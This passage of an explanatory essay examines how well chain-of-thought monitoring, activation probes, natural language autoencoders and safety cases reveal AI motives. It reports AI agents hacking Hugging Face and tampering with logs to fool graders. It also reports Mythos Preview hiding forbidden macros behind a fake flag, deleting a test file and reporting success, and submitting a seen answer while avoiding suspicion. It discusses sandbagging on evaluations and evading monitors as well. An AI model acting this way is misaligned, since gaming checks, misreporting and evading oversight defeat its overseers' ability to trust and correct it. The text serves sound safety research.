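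Even reasoning this explicit leaves room for disagreement about motives. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. By its count, that was the primary motive for about 60% of the sampled agents, while 30% mainly wanted solutions and other agents' attempts. METR adds that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that nobody had time to check the classifications closely. If the investigators could have run the model, they could have told it that no grader would read its transcript and counted how often it still joined the attack. Without that test, their figures are counts of what agents wrote, the same kind of evidence that Anthropic's July account relies on.

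In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also tampered with the record so that it showed one command while a different one ran. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but could not rule out subtler cases. They found no similar interest among the agents in altering their written reasoning, and are not sure why. One possibility they raise is that OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, so the agents had not learned to worry about graders reading it. OpenAI likewise found that its models' reasoning was highly explicit about attempts to deceive graders.

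In these transcripts, the reasoning was in one respect more trustworthy than the record of actions. With Mythos 5, the record of actions was more trustworthy, because its actions were plain to see and its stated belief explained them badly.

OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR's transcripts contained altered results. Both can be true if the monitors read different records from METR's transcripts, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts.

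The investigators' AI analysts were another source of error. They were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents. METR found that these analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. The investigators could not read millions of words by hand in six days, so they accepted this risk and said they were less confident in their conclusions than they would be for a simpler incident.

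### Whether a monitor would have caught it

OpenAI is more hopeful about the same written reasoning. It says its current system for monitoring the chain of thought, had it been running, would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The timeline makes this believable. According to METR, an agent started the main message board late on July 8, and the first break-in at Hugging Face came early on July 11, more than two days later. By then the agents had exchanged thousands of messages about cheating and discussed them openly in their reasoning. A monitor also has an easier job than an investigator, because it only has to notice that an agent is writing about breaking into something, not work out whether the agent's stated reason is the real one.

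Still, the claim is about a system that OpenAI improved with knowledge of this incident, and a known attack is easier to find than a new one. Küsters objects, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, that being able to detect something in one agent's record is not the same as raising a useful alarm across millions of records. This objection is weaker for the Hugging Face attack than for most of the incidents a monitor would need to catch. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, it would produce about 30 false alarms among 30,000 runs, which would hardly hide 1,200 agents acting together. Among a million runs it would produce about 1,000, and a single agent acting alone, as Mythos 5 did, could easily go unnoticed.

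People must also act on an alarm. Agents gained administrator access to the same internal system on June 26, and their activity caused an outage on July 4 that led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, rebuilt the system and wiped the old messages. It approved new experiments on July 7, and agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI has since begun to examine chains of thought much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

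### How often models mention what changed their answers

Neither set of incidents shows how often written reasoning leaves out a cause, because nobody knows the true causes. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by supplying the cause themselves.

Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a professor favoured the answer, and another was a note giving the model improperly obtained information. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The researchers corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

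These rates mean that silence is weak evidence. Suppose we think it equally likely that a hint did or did not affect an answer, and the model mentions a quarter of the hints that affect it and never invents one. If its reasoning mentions no hint, the probability that a hint affected the answer is still

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time. Although nobody had trained it to hide anything, it mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases in most of the settings.

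This seems to conflict with the behavior of OpenAI's agents, which constantly wrote about their cheating. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can follow a hint without any intermediate steps. It can read "the professor thinks it's C" and choose C. An attack that lasts for days takes thousands of steps, and an agent has to keep track of them somewhere.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can compute only so many steps in sequence before it has to write something. On a hard enough task, it must therefore put intermediate results into text. On an easier task, it may write out its reasoning from habit, without needing to. Korbak and colleagues argue that monitoring is most dependable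 when the harmful behaviour itself needs long reasoning, and that it will still miss some things.

Mythos 5 fits this account well. It had to write out its plan, where anyone could read it. But a model can interpret each new result as part of a simulation without working through any written steps, so this tendency can shape the chain of thought without appearing in it, much as a hint can. The chain of thought is therefore a better guide to what a model is about to do than to why it is doing it.

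Korbak and colleagues also call the opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only results could make reasoning drift away from readable language, and rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach models to hide what they are doing. Future models might also reason without text. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and deploy a model.

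The second danger can arise by accident. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that configuration errors had caused some of its training runs to train on the chain of thought, which it works hard to avoid. It froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and added safeguards.

By late 2026, the newest models had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor's record with one model is a poor guide to how much it will miss in the next. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning. This weakens the argument from necessity, because the model needs written reasoning for fewer problems, but it does not show that the model conceals harmful plans.

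### What reading the chain of thought still achieves

Written reasoning is more useful for rejecting a plan than for approving it. If the water planner writes that the engineers won't notice the problem with the old valve, the engineers should reject the plan, even if they aren't sure that the sentence affected it. They learn little about the valve if the planner writes that it will hold.

Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring show that including a model's reasoning can make a monitor better or worse at catching harmful actions. An AI monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning mentioned a simulation and the monitor concluded that nobody was being harmed. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. With the research model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model eventually wrote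 that it had attacked a real company, and it flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone. A developer who ran the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents, though probably with more false alarms. Anthropic also found that a newer monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Written reasoning has also helped developers trace the source of bad behaviour. OpenAI searched the chains of thought from earlier training and found that cheating had increased during the runs that led to the Hugging Face incident. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a hidden program broke into where the program was stored and copied it. The copy matched perfectly, so the training rewarded it, and a grader that looked only at the finished work could not have detected the cheating.

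## Reading the activations behind a plan: a Sokoban player and the audits of Claude

A planner's written reasoning can leave out why it chose its plan, so researchers have looked for the reason in the planner's activations. They then need a way to check what they find. The clearest results so far come from small networks that play a puzzle game, because anyone can compare the plan read from the activations with the moves that follow.

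### A plan laid out on a board

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. The network learned by trial and error. Its designers gave it no search program and no model of how the game responds to moves, so any planning it did had to come from training.

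In each of its three layers, the network keeps 32 activations for every square of the grid. The researchers labelled each square with the direction in which the player would next push a box off it (up, down, left or right), or with "never" if the player would not do so. They trained probes to predict the label from the 32 activations at that square. Each probe has 32 weights for each of the five labels, or 160 in all, so it has little capacity to work out a plan by itself. Other probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. The researchers always had the correct labels because they could let the network finish the game and see what it did, an advantage nobody has with the diamond in the vault.

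The probes did far better than similar probes that were given the board instead of the activations. When the predicted labels were drawn on the board, they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The predictions improved when the researchers made the network wait five turns before its first move, as one would expect if it was still working on its plan.

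The network might compute such a plan without using it, so the researchers tried changing the plan. They built boards with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. To push the network towards label k at some square, they added the probe's weights for that label, w_k, to the activations g at that square:

g → g + w_k.

They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they repeated this with random weights of similar size.

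| Layer changed | Player's route: probe | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely from one random set to another. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can send the player the other way. So a high success rate for the probe's weights proves little unless it is compared with the rate for random weights. The most convincing result is for boxes in the third layer, where the probe's weights usually worked and random weights almost never did.

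### Why the network picks one route over another

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reverse-engineered a network of the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes. In each of the three layers, the 32 activations per square form 32 channels that each cover the whole board, for a total of 96. In 59 of these channels, a high activation on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction, or in one of a few directions.

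To test this interpretation, they erased what these 59 path channels carried over from earlier moves, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%. The difference was only partly due to the number of channels, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered the share by 41.3%.

The channels also gave better control over the network than probes did. Changing the channels for the player's movement redirected the network's next move in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.7% for a probe. The researchers' explanation is that probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict a plan well and still partly identify the wrong activations.

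Once they knew where the plan was, they could see in the weights how the network builds it:

1. Some weights start short pieces of route next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Others extend each piece, and they continue straight ahead more readily than they turn.
3. An obstacle puts a negative value at the end of a piece. The weights that extend routes carry this value back along the piece and erase it.
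4. If two routes compete for a square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

This explains why the network usually takes the shorter of two routes. Its path channels do not represent length. Short routes usually win because they are the first to connect a box to a target. An observer could easily think the network compares lengths, since training deducted a tenth of a point for every move and its play on ordinary test boards would support that explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues used what they knew of the planner's internals to predict and produce an exception that its usual behaviour gave no reason to expect, in which the network took the longer route.

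Taufeeque and colleagues also multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which let the network solve a forty-by-forty board even though it was trained on ten-by-ten boards. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks that they trained separately.

They still describe their account as partial. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and erasing the channels outside the plan lowered the score, so those channels clearly do something. Sokoban was also an unusually convenient case, because the network's activations have the same layout as the board, there are only four directions, and nothing in training rewarded the network for concealing its plan. Nobody has explained in comparable detail how a large language model selects a plan.

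### A rhyme planned before the line

Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one token at a time, but when it composes a rhyming couplet it plans the second line's rhyme in advance, according to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). When the model reaches the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its activations already represent possible rhymes for the next line, such as "rabbit". A model could in principle compose a couplet without a plan, by writing most of the second line and only then looking for a rhyme.

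This is a very small plan, but it doesn't show in the output until the last word. Anthropic later repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, the tool it then used to investigate the hacking incidents.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

The Sokoban probes could find only what the researchers had thought to label. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences, without researchers having to specify what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it from two networks that both start as copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

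The verbalizer takes an activation h, meaning the list of numbers that one layer computes at one token, and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation from it. If R(z) is its attempt, training tries to minimise

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, as training reinforces the descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

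To measure success, the researchers compare L with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders in the study reach 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions lose between a fifth and two fifths of the variation in the activations. Nobody knows how much of the lost variation matters. In the Sokoban network, a small difference between two activations can decide which way a box goes, and a description could leave out a difference like that and still score well.

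The formula doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two networks could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did become garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first train both networks on ordinary summaries, which gets the score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and later penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far. They also looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the words' plain meaning.

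The verbalizer is a reporter in the sense of the vault problem, but its training uses no human labels, so it has no human judge to imitate. Instead, it begins by imitating one model's guesses about what another is thinking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for the first stage of training, and was told to imagine what a language model must be thinking at a given point in a text. The researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases.

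### From a rabbit to a mouse

When the researchers applied the tool to Opus 4.6 at the line break after "grab it", the description kept returning to a rabbit. To find out whether this was the model's plan, they rewrote the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrot" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

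Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description).

They then changed the model's activation at the line break, and nowhere else, to

h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". One of its new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may have been spread over several tokens, or it may have mattered more in another layer.

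The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment was less open to this objection. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions included a note that even numbers earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than it did under random steering.

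This is good evidence that the description identified something that affected the choice. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour, and the researchers found that the experiment does not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

### What the audits of Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release safety tests of Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the tool's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it, and often before the question gave any plausible hint of it. The researchers came to suspect that the training data contained questions translated into English whose answers were still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched it. This is the best confirmed of the case studies, because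 the descriptions led to evidence that people could check without trusting the tool.

In another test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. A reader of the transcript can see that the model misreported the tool's result, but not whether it meant to deceive the user.

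The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and then relied on its own answer. They referred to deception only at the misreported number, not before it, so the researchers think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. They checked where 491 came from with a method that estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 contributed more than one for numbers ending in 92. This supports the explanation that the model relied on its own answer, but it is not evidence about the model's intent.

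The researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They picked 50 tokens at random from each transcript, generated a description for each token, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate in ordinary conversations on Claude's website was under 1%.

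The model's beliefs can't be checked directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed when the belief should have. It was lower for transcripts from real use than for many of the evaluations. They also steered the model, as Anthropic had done with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the measure rose when they steered towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered away from it. When they made the prompts in eleven evaluations more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every one.

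The measure therefore does seem to track suspicion, but the percentages mean little by themselves. If the 50 descriptions were independent, a rate of 26% would require only about 0.6% of descriptions to mention a test:

1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26.

The same model would have scored about 6% with ten tokens per transcript instead of 50. The rates are more useful for comparing evaluations.

The tool can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it might be in a test more often than the descriptions of its activations showed this suspicion. The randomly sampled tokens tended to fall outside the short passage where the model said so, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no awareness of a test. If none of the descriptions mention a test, that is therefore weak evidence that the model suspects nothing.

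### Unwritten thoughts about graders in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes similar work on early versions of that model. In one training task, the instructions ruled out macros, which are small programs inside a document. The model used them anyway and set an unused variable called No_macro_used to "True" at the top of its script. It wrote nothing about its reasons, but the descriptions of its activations at that point included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

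In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is not the same as modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, though the model never wrote about one.

Readers of these transcripts could have caught both violations without the activations. The activations add a likely reason, but Anthropic did not test whether the thoughts about graders affected what the model did. In the second task, the instructions also mentioned a reward for passing the tests, so we would expect the model to represent being graded.

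Internal evidence can also count in a model's favour. Mythos Preview was once told to avoid certain database records because they contained the answer to its task, but it ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and the model then submitted it with a margin of error wide enough to avoid suspicion. An investigator with only the search command could not have told whether the search was too broad by accident or on purpose.

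However, a feature's presence doesn't establish what it does, even when it looks like a motive. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to submit some code and searched another program's memory for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model searched less, because it more often stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, because the model then didn't consider searching the memory and worked by ordinary means. So the feature seems to represent both the idea of the risky act and the reason not to do it.

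Some influences would be hard to guess from any plan. Steering an early version of Mythos Preview towards feeling "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. Steering it towards frustration had the opposite effect.

Anthropic also measured test awareness in its automated audits of this model. After excluding scenarios that mention testing, it found awareness in 7.6% of turns, mostly unstated, and could not classify another 9.4%. In internal programming work, seven of about 2,700 turns showed test awareness. A probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, and without a ground truth it is hard to tell which was wrong more often.

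### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can test an auditor by training a model to have a known hidden motive and seeing whether the auditor finds it. Anthropic did this with a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It trained the variant on invented documents about a fake study of reward models, which are networks that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Anthropic then trained the variant to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

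An AI agent then investigated the variant. The agent won if it discovered that the variant knew its odd habits exploited the biases of reward models, but not if it only spotted the habits. By Anthropic's count, agents with a natural language autoencoder, but without access to the training data, won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

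This is a clear improvement, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. Ten independent audits with a 13% success rate would have about a 75% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

But the company would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right. In the experiment, the grader knew the answer.

The autoencoder also did not help agents find more of the odd habits. It mainly helped them connect a habit, such as the chocolate, to reward-model bias. Agents that could search the documents from the variant's early training did well without it, because they soon found the fake study.

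Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder on generic text that did not include the fake study, but they built the verbalizer from a copy of the variant, so its weights contained knowledge of the study. When the verbalizer described a chocolate recipe as a known reward-model bias, the idea could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer itself. This hardly matters for the audit, because the knowledge came from the variant either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know why a planner made a particular choice.

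### Descriptions that are partly invented

The verbalizer's descriptions often contain made-up details. Its description of a text about Korean historical records, for example, referred to a specific source that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative in other ways.

The verbalizer's claims about the general theme of a text are right more often than its claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens is more likely to be true. The reconstructor also provides a weak check, because deleting true claims from a description damages the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The difference is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. False claims that are related to the text help the reconstructor more than unrelated ones do, so training somewhat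 reinforces the verbalizer's plausible errors.

All these findings are about claims that people can check against the text, unlike a claim such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader." The hope is that the same patterns hold for claims of that kind. Repetition protects less against systematic error, because a verbalizer that tends to infer deception from any awkward situation would do so at token after token.

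Researchers can work around this by treating a description as a lead and looking for other evidence. They had a second source of evidence for the misplaced Russian answers, the rigged tool and the edited reward. The description of the macro trick has much less support.

### Unspoken words and the Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced another technique, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian records how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens searches the activations for patterns that correspond to words the model is able to say, even if it is not about to say them. Only a few of these words are active at any moment. Anthropic takes them to be the concepts the model is reasoning with. They are not copies of the input or predictions of the next token.

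Suppose someone asks a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the model probably uses the idea of a spider to get from one to the other. Researchers can test this by replacing the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". If the model does use the idea, its answer should change from eight to six.

Anthropic reports that the patterns have a causal role in tasks that need such intermediate ideas, and that the model can use one pattern in many ways. For instance, once "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

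This is promising for someone checking a plan, because steps the planner reasoned through without writing them down may appear as a short list of words. But the list would give little idea of how the concepts are related. If "engineer", "approve" and "valve" are active together, the planner might be predicting that the engineers will approve, or working out what they need to know about the valve. Anthropic also says that most of what a language model does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts, does not involve these patterns. A habit that influences a choice without intermediate reasoning could be invisible to the lens, just as it can be absent from the chain of thought.

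### How much of a plan's origin people can read

In the Sokoban network, researchers can read the planned route, the alternative routes and the mechanism that selects among them. In large language models, they can read some of a plan's content, such as an intended rhyme, and can often detect that a model suspects it is being tested. They sometimes find a motive. They mostly cannot recover which other plans the model considered or why it chose the one it did.

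Natural language autoencoders are not built to show this. Each description covers one token in one layer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it gives no insight into the algorithm the model carries out. The choice of layer can determine what an auditor sees. In the variant with the hidden motive, descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

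The tool also produces about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so a complete reading of a 10,000-token transcript would run to about five million tokens. Auditors of a long-running agent therefore have to choose which activations to read, and they may choose wrongly. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with an implanted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to state the trigger, even when other methods can find it.

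The water company could still use these tools on step seven of its plan. Its engineers could generate descriptions at the tokens where the planner chooses the old valve. If several descriptions mentioned the engineers' approval and none mentioned water pressure, the engineers could edit approval out, steer the planner with the difference between the original and edited versions, and see whether step seven changed. If it did, they would have good reason to think the planner chose the step to please them, and to test the valve before relying on it. They would learn much less if the descriptions never mentioned approval.

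## Whether activation readings can support a safety case

If a planner's activations reveal a harmful motive, engineers can stop the plan. A safety case, however, has to show that no such motive exists or that it could do no serious harm. Activation readings are much weaker evidence for either claim, because the tools miss so much. Developers have therefore looked for arguments that hold whatever the model's motives are.

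### An argument that ignores motives

Google DeepMind published such an argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined it from outside the company. The top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm in its deployment even if it were misaligned. Two claims support it:

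1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is roughly knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both claims are true, the top claim follows whatever the model's goals are, because a model that can't work out who will read its plan can't tailor the plan to deceive them.

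The argument holds if the model lacks either stealth or awareness. If the tests leave a 10% chance that it has the stealth and a 20% chance that it has the awareness, the chance that it has both is at most 10%. That chance would be 2% if the two abilities were independent, but a generally capable model is likely to have both or neither.

For the first claim, DeepMind cites researchers who think that scheming takes situational awareness. It also argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second claim, it relies on the model's poor results in five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model must do something subversive and then erase the traces. In another, it must phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring system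 misses it.

### What the reviewers found missing

Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, but found that it left much undefined. The case does not define severe harm, so they set their own threshold of a billion dollars in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind alone or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

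The case also doesn't specify whether the system includes the tools, memory and other software around the model. This matters because the tests mostly examine the model alone, and the software can supply some of what the model lacks. For instance, the model can learn where it is running from notes saved in earlier sessions, and a series of actions that each look harmless can together cause harm without the model needing much stealth.

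The reviewers challenge the comparison with employees by citing two accidents that caused large losses without anyone needing stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, at an estimated cost of two billion dollars or more in the UK alone. In 2012, an erroneous software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over 460 million dollars.

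The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' threshold, and DeepMind's argument is about deliberate harm rather than accidents. But the examples still weaken the first claim. A model trying to cause an outage would need to get only one bad change through review, and that change could look like an honest mistake.

Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must modify a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. They think only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully support DeepMind's claim, and that two others count weakly against it. In one of those two, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model does badly on tasks like these, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities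 in real use.

The most serious gap for an argument from inability is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Suppose that before the tests we think there is a 60% chance that the model lacks stealth, a 30% chance that it has stealth and would show it, and a 10% chance that it has stealth and would hide it. A model that lacks stealth will fail, and so will one that hides it. A model that would show its stealth fails, say, 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it lacks stealth rises to

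0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 82%.

The failure is useful evidence that the model lacks stealth, but it also raises the chance that the model is hiding its stealth from 10% to about 14%. However many such tests the model fails, the chance that it really lacks stealth can't go above 0.6/0.7, or about 86%.

A model has to recognise a test to sandbag, so a model without situational awareness could not do it. But DeepMind's evidence that the model lacks situational awareness also comes from tests, and the reviewers object that the case assumes what it is meant to show. A failed test is evidence of inability only if the model was trying, so the evidence depends on the model's motives even though the argument's top claim does not.

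Reading activations could help find abilities that a model has but doesn't show. The reviewers point out that DeepMind did not use interpretability for this. Black-box methods can also help. For example, developers can give a model a little training to do well on a test and check whether its score rises by more than that training should allow.

The reviewers also argue that behavioural tests alone cannot give the level of assurance that such a critical deployment requires. As in aviation, black-box testing alone cannot establish failure rates of around one in a billion, and no method of reading activations comes close to doing so. Their argument therefore supports combining different kinds of evidence, including evidence about how the company works, more than it supports white-box evidence in particular.

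They also held the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or meant it as research. They consider the case's gaps typical of the field.

### When an argument from inability expires

An argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability stops working when the model gains that ability. DeepMind expected its case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this limit to anything measurable. The reviewers note that developers are working to add many of the abilities DeepMind says the model lacks. An agent is more useful if it understands its own situation, plans creatively, or can tell what others believe.

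Four months is also short compared with the time it takes to check a case. The review took three months and appeared almost a year after DeepMind's paper. Even if the reviewers had started on the day of publication, the case would have had about a month left when they finished.

The reviewers recommend that a safety case list the events that would require a new assessment, such as a new model version, a jump in test results, a wider deployment or new information about threats. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% connect their claims to monitoring and decisions during operation.

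The expiry can also be hard to notice, because a test of stealth stops working once the model is stealthy enough to beat it, and the test's score may look the same as before.

In their later paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues reused DeepMind's safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write product code. They dropped the case's assumption about oversight and found that its time limit caused new problems. The agent's abilities could grow while the claim was still supposed to hold. Some of its code would also remain in robots that customers had already bought, even if the company stopped using the agent when the case expired.

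This argument would already be difficult to make for the OpenAI agents that tampered with their own records in the 2026 hacking incidents. The incidents do not refute DeepMind's case, because the agents were not DeepMind's models and their stealth was often clumsy. But a developer whose model behaves as these agents did needs a different argument.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to companies' reports on their internal use of AI, helps show what that argument could be. It divides the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Harm requires all three, so good evidence that any one is missing is enough. DeepMind's case is mainly about means. Access limits and monitoring reduce the model's opportunity but also make it less useful. The guide lists interpretability results as evidence about motive, along with tests that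 tempt the model to misbehave, records of cheating in training, and logs of misbehaviour in use. As models become more capable and companies give them more access, a safety case has to depend more on evidence about motive.

### How rarely safety cases look inside

So far, few published safety cases use evidence from inside the model. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that 42 use evidence from testing, and they infer it in another four. Only six use mechanistic evidence, which explains a system's behaviour by how it works inside, and the reviewers infer it in another four. These ten may not involve activations, because the category also includes formal checks of a system's parts.

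The count ends in August 2025, before natural language autoencoders. It covers research papers, some of which are not about AI, so we can learn little from it about the evidence companies use privately. Evidence isn't worse for being rare, but an engineer who wants to put activation readings in a safety case has few examples to copy.

### What probes catch, and how often they are wrong

The simplest white-box evidence comes from a probe that scores each answer for deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained these probes on simple examples, such as answers a model gave when told to be honest or dishonest, and then tested them on more realistic situations. In one, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperformed on a safety test.

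The probes scored a deceptive answer higher than an honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, they caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. These results are impressive for such a simple tool, and DeepMind's case lacked a test like the sandbagging one. Even so, the researchers concluded that the probes weren't good enough for a robust defence.

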